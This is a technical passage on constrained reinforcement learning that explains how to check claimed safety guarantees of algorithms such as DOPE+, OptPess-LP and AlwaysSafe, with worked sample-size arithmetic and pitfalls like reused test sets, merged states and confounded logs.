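If no damage is acceptable, a simpler test is to reject an action the first time it causes damage, because a single instance proves that the risk is not zero. With this rule, from Castellano and colleagues, rejecting an action that causes damage 1% of the time takes 100 trials on average (own arithmetic), while $1/g^2$ for the same action is 10,000.

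## Checking a claimed guarantee

A claim that an algorithm "learns safely" may rest on any of the theorems covered so far, or only on an experiment in which no safety violation was observed. Five questions are usually enough to determine which. They are best asked in order, because a bad answer to an early one makes the rest unnecessary.

1. Which quantity does the theorem bound? It may be expected cost, the probability of failure or the cost of each step, and the total may let episodes under budget offset episodes over it. The inequality in the theorem is a better guide than the abstract.
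2. Which episodes does it cover? Some theorems cover only the returned policy, some cover every episode up to $K$, and some start after a warm-up phase. Plots can also omit a phase that the theorem includes.
3. What did the designer have to know beforehand, and how could a real operator find it out?
4. Which data does the bound use? This includes who chose the actions, whether the test data were fresh, how often someone tested, and what the failure probabilities add up to.
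5. Does the code use the constants of the theorem? One check doesn't even need the code. Compute the published bonus with a visit count of $K$, the most that any state-action pair can have at one step. If every policy is still over budget, the planner never had a solution, so the experiment either ran the baseline throughout or used other constants.

Yu and colleagues' experiment comparing DOPE+ with DOPE is a good test case. The DOPE+ theorem bounds the hard violation over all $K$ episodes, which is the strongest kind of expected-cost guarantee. The prior knowledge it requires is harder to obtain, because the baseline was a randomly drawn policy with expected cost below 15, and checking that exactly requires the true transition probabilities. The experiment also set $\delta=0.01$, and the theorem's total failure probability is $14\delta$, so the guarantee may fail in up to 14% of runs.

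### One policy or every policy

To see what published constants can do, take an environment of the same size, with three states, two actions, 30 steps, 200,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$. Let the budget be 18 and the baseline's cost 13, which gives a margin of 5. (The margin in the experiment was only 3.)

OptPess-LP, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, leaves the baseline once the baseline's pessimistic cost is less than half the margin above its true cost. Even if the estimated costs and transitions are exact, the bonuses over the episode must add up to less than 2.5:

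$$30\,(1+30\cdot 3)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}<2.5,\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16S^2AHK}{\delta}\approx 25.9.$$

The learner can switch away from the baseline only after about 31 million visits, at every step, to each state-action pair that the baseline uses. A run of 200,000 episodes is too short for that, so the learner follows the baseline throughout. If the baseline divides its time evenly between the six pairs, the switch takes about 185 million episodes (own calculation).

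Certifying the baseline from its own episode costs is far cheaper. Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 2.5 when

$$30\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}\le 2.5,$$

which takes 332 episodes. Adding the measurement noise that Liu and colleagues allow at each step raises this to 354 (own arithmetic).

The two numbers differ by a factor of exactly $2(1+HS)^2Z/\ln(1/\delta)$, or about 93,000. The union bound over states, actions, steps and episodes, together with a looser constant, contributes a factor of about 11. The remaining factor, $(1+HS)^2=8{,}281$, arises because the guarantee has to cover every policy, including any for which every estimated next-state probability might be wrong at every step, with each error adding as much as possible to the remaining cost. When the operator tests a single policy, its episode costs already include the effect of the true transitions, so the operator doesn't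 need to estimate the transitions separately (own derivation).

The larger sample gives valid bounds for every policy that stays on well-visited state-action pairs, while the 332 episodes are enough to certify only the baseline. But part of the difference in sample size comes from a loose proof, as the narrower bonuses of later algorithms show.

### The bonus of DOPE+ in the same run

The main term of a bonus can be a poor guide to its size. In full, the published transition bonus of DOPE+ is

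$$U_h(s,a)=8\sqrt H\,\varepsilon_h(s,a)+4S\sqrt{\frac{HA}{K}}+\frac{2\sqrt{HK/A}\;L+\eta}{N_h(s,a)-1},$$

$$\eta=\big(19HS+2H^{1.5}S+10^4H^2S^2\big)L^2,\qquad L=\ln\frac{HSAK}{\delta}\approx 22.0,$$

where $\varepsilon_h(s,a)$ is the upper limit on the summed transition radii that depends only on the count. The table gives the smallest value that each term can take during the run, reached only by a pair that the agent visits at the same step in all 200,000 episodes (own arithmetic).

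| Term | Per step | Over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $8\sqrt H\,\varepsilon_h$ | 1.66 | 50 |
| $4S\sqrt{HA/K}$ | 0.21 | 6.2 |
| $2\sqrt{HK/A}\,L/(N_h-1)$ | 0.38 | 11 |
| $\eta/(N_h-1)$ | 196,000 | 5.9 million |

An episode's total cost can't exceed 30, so the last term is at least 196,000 times too large to be useful throughout the run. Even without it, the main term alone is far above the budget of 18. The second term doesn't shrink with more visits, and at 6.2 it exceeds both the experiment's margin of 3 and the more generous margin of 5. With a margin of 3, the baseline would pass the pessimistic test only in a run planned for more than a trillion episodes (our calculation).

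The factor $10^4$ comes from the part of the proof about compounding errors, where the estimated transition probability is wrong at one step and the estimated remaining cost is wrong at the next state. Yu and colleagues bound each error by a radius of the form $6\sqrt{PL/N}+94L/N$. Multiplying the two radii gives four products whose coefficients sum to $(6+94)^2=10{,}000$, and most of that is $94^2$ (own derivation). A more careful proof could probably reduce the constant a great deal, so its size is weak evidence about how much data the algorithm needs in practice.

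### Which constants the experiments used

Yu and colleagues' plots begin once the planner has a solution, and they include curves for both DOPE and DOPE+. With the published DOPE+ bonus, however, no policy would have met the budget in any of the 200,000 episodes, so the code behind the plots must have used a smaller bonus or capped it. The same is true of DOPE, whose bonus adds at least 40 units to every episode with the coefficient of $2H$ that Yu and colleagues quote (own arithmetic).

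The experiment's description gives the horizon, the budget and $\delta$, but no scaling factor for either algorithm. It also omits how many episodes each algorithm spent on the baseline, which would have hinted at the scaling factors because a smaller bonus lets the planner find a solution sooner. Without either number, a reader can't tell whether the lower regret of DOPE+ comes from its design or from the choice of scaling factors.

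In the AlwaysSafe experiments, Simão and colleagues made the confidence intervals tighter than the derivation allows. The abstract policy's guarantee still holds, but the versions that test the detailed policy rely on those intervals. If the tightening also applied outside the cliff environment, the theorem doesn't cover those versions as they were run.

The cost of each policy was also estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. In the two-room problem, where the budget is 0.1, such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.0095. A policy with a true cost of 0.1125 would appear within budget about 11% of the time (own arithmetic). This error is avoidable in a tabular benchmark because the experimenter knows the true model and can compute each policy's expected cost exactly.

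Simão and colleagues link to their code. In such code, any extra multiplier should appear in the line that computes the bonus or the interval.

### What zero observed violations show

If the code used the published constants and never switched from the baseline policy, a record with no constraint violations is evidence that the baseline is safe. If the code used smaller constants, the record is evidence about that modified algorithm in that environment. Neither result tests the theorem, whose proof doesn't need experimental support.

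The number of runs also limits what an absence of violations can show. After five independent runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a run has a violation is 45%. The bound falls to 14% after 20 such runs, 3% after 100, and 1% after 299 (own arithmetic).

A control makes such an experiment more informative. OptCMDP, which has no safety mechanism, exceeded the budget in the experiments of both Bura and colleagues and Simão and colleagues, so those environments could at least reveal an unsafe learner. Yu and colleagues compared only two cautious algorithms. As a control, I would suggest reducing their bonus to zero in steps and reporting where violations begin. If there are no violations even at zero, the environment can't test the bonus.

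An operator may still prefer smaller constants, because the published ones can make learning impossible. The operator can recover a guarantee by letting the algorithm propose policies and certifying each one separately on fresh episodes. A proposed policy may be unsafe, so the operator runs it in only some of the episodes during the test and runs the baseline in the rest. With a budget of 18 and a baseline cost of 13, a policy that might cost as much as 30 can run in at most $5/17$ of the episodes. Collecting its 332 episodes therefore takes about 1,130 episodes in total.

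That is enough to certify a policy whose average cost is 15.5 or less. Certifying one with an average cost of 17.5 takes 8,290 episodes of that policy, or about 28,000 including the baseline episodes. Certifying 100 policies one after another, each with a failure probability of $\delta/100$, takes 664 episodes per policy and about 226,000 altogether (own arithmetic). Separate certificates are practical for an operator who changes the policy occasionally, but they can't replace a bound over all policies if the policy changes every episode.

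### A reused test set

Everything so far assumes that the data and the model meet the theorem's conditions. If they don't, the policy can be unsafe even when the proof and the code are correct, and more data may not help.

The most common problem is probably a test set that was also used to choose the policy. Suppose an operator tests 100 policies with the same true cost, each on 332 episodes with a standard deviation of 3, and keeps the one with the lowest average. That average will typically be about 0.4 below the true cost (own arithmetic). The sign of this problem is an average cost that rises on new episodes by more than sampling error explains. It is also a warning sign if a report doesn't say how many policies were tried.

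The remedy is either to use fresh test data or to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates, including discarded ones. For 100 candidates, dividing $\delta$ doubles the episodes needed per candidate from 332 to 664.

### Dynamics that drift

If the environment changes, the baseline's average cost can change even if the baseline stays the same. To detect this, an operator can compare the average cost of 4,145 early baseline episodes with that of 4,145 recent ones and raise an alarm if it has risen by more than 1. If each batch comes from a stable period, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, and the test detects a rise of 2 with probability at least 99% (own arithmetic). However, the operator has to keep running the baseline even after finding a better policy, and the test can miss a change that affects only actions the baseline never takes.

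After an alarm, the old episodes are no longer valid evidence unless the operator can bound the size of the change. The simplest remedy is to discard them and certify again. Each new certificate needs its own share of the failure probability. Giving the $j$-th certificate $\delta/(j(j+1))$ keeps the total below $\delta$, however many are issued. With this allocation, the tenth certificate requires about 670 episodes (own arithmetic).

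### Merged states

Designers often merge states to keep tables small. This breaks the grouping condition of AlwaysSafe if an action's cost or outcomes differ between the merged states. The next state may then depend on how the agent reached the current one, and the process is no longer Markov.

Suppose a designer records two corridors as one state, and the robot collides on 2% of trips through the first and 20% of trips through the second. The log holds 900 trips through the first corridor, with 18 collisions, and 100 through the second, with 20. The pooled collision rate is 3.8%, and Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta=0.01$ gives an upper bound of 8.6%. A planner with a collision budget of 10% would therefore approve a policy that always uses the second corridor, where the true rate is 20%. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would tighten the bound without correcting this error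 (own arithmetic).

The operator can detect the error by splitting the counts by a variable that the state leaves out, such as the previous state or the time of day. Here the split gives 18 in 900 against 20 in 100, a difference far too large to be chance. Adding the missing variable to the state fixes the error. In the OptPess-LP example, going from three states to six raises the required visits from 31 million to about 129 million (own arithmetic). A certificate from complete episodes of a single policy still takes 332 episodes, because it needs only independent episodes and doesn't use the states.

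### Costs that miss the harm

Simão and colleagues describe the cost function as a proxy for the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour. For example, if a delivery robot's cost counts bumper contacts, a policy that passes very close to people can have a low cost because they jump out of the way. Optimisation makes this worse because the planner searches for rewarding behaviour that the cost doesn't record.

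A rise in complaints, repairs or near misses while the recorded cost stays flat suggests that the cost misses some harm. To check, the operator can have people review a random sample of complete episodes. If they review 299 and find no unrecorded harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes contain it. To reach the same conclusion with one case found, they need a sample of 473, with the size fixed in advance (own arithmetic). This review is slow and expensive, and the operator has to repeat it for each new policy, because the old policy may never have come near the behaviour that causes the harm. Once the operator knows what harm the cost misses, they can add it as a second cost with its own budget, but old logs may not contain the measurements.

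### Hidden causes in logged decisions

Logged human decisions can depend on things that nobody recorded. Suppose a worker chooses the delivery robot's route. In 80% of episodes, the worker looks ahead and takes the fast route only if the aisle is clear. In the rest, the worker takes the fast route without looking. The aisle is crowded half the time, but only one in six of the logged fast runs meets a crowd. With 5,000 such runs and $\delta=0.01$, the upper bound is 0.188. An operator with a budget of 0.2 would therefore certify a policy that always goes fast, although its true cost is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

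The counts can look normal even when the people who chose the logged actions used information missing from the log. One clue is that the crowding rate on the same route differs between workers. Another is that a policy's cost in its first real episodes is much higher than its certificate allows. Medical logs are particularly prone to this problem because doctors observe things about patients that the record doesn't contain.

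Recording what the worker saw would solve the problem for future logs, but it would add states. The other remedy is to choose the route at random in some episodes, without letting the worker intervene. If the slow route is known to cost 0.1 and the fast one might cost 1, the robot can take the fast route in one episode out of nine without exceeding the budget. Collecting 100 randomised fast runs would then take about 900 episodes (own arithmetic).

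### Solver tolerance

Linear-programming software accepts solutions that break a constraint slightly. This is usually harmless, but the best policy tends to use the whole budget, so even a tiny error puts it over budget.

Very large bonuses make the error worse. In the run above, the published DOPE+ bonus gives an untried pair a coefficient of about 39 billion. If the software divides the budget constraint by its largest coefficient and accepts an error of $10^{-9}$, the original constraint can be off by 39 units of cost, more than an episode can incur (own arithmetic). To detect this, the operator can recompute the policy's pessimistic cost by working backwards through the steps, and run the baseline if the result is over budget. This calculation takes little time compared with solving the program. Lowering the planner's budget by 0.001 allows for ordinary rounding errors and, with a margin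 of 5, reduces reward by at most 0.006 per episode (own arithmetic).

The version of AlwaysSafe that lowers the planner's budget until the detailed policy passes may also never finish. Each reduction is proportional to the remaining excess over the true budget, so the reductions shrink as the policy gets close. In the two-room example, where the probability of room X lies between 0.8 and 1, each round removes 62.5% of the excess. After ten rounds, the worst-case cost is about 1.4 millionths over budget, and in exact arithmetic the loop never ends (own derivation). Simão and colleagues mention that the test could allow a small error, which would make the algorithm approximately safe. The loop can finish without weakening the guarantee if the reductions aim slightly below the true budget while the test still uses the true budget.
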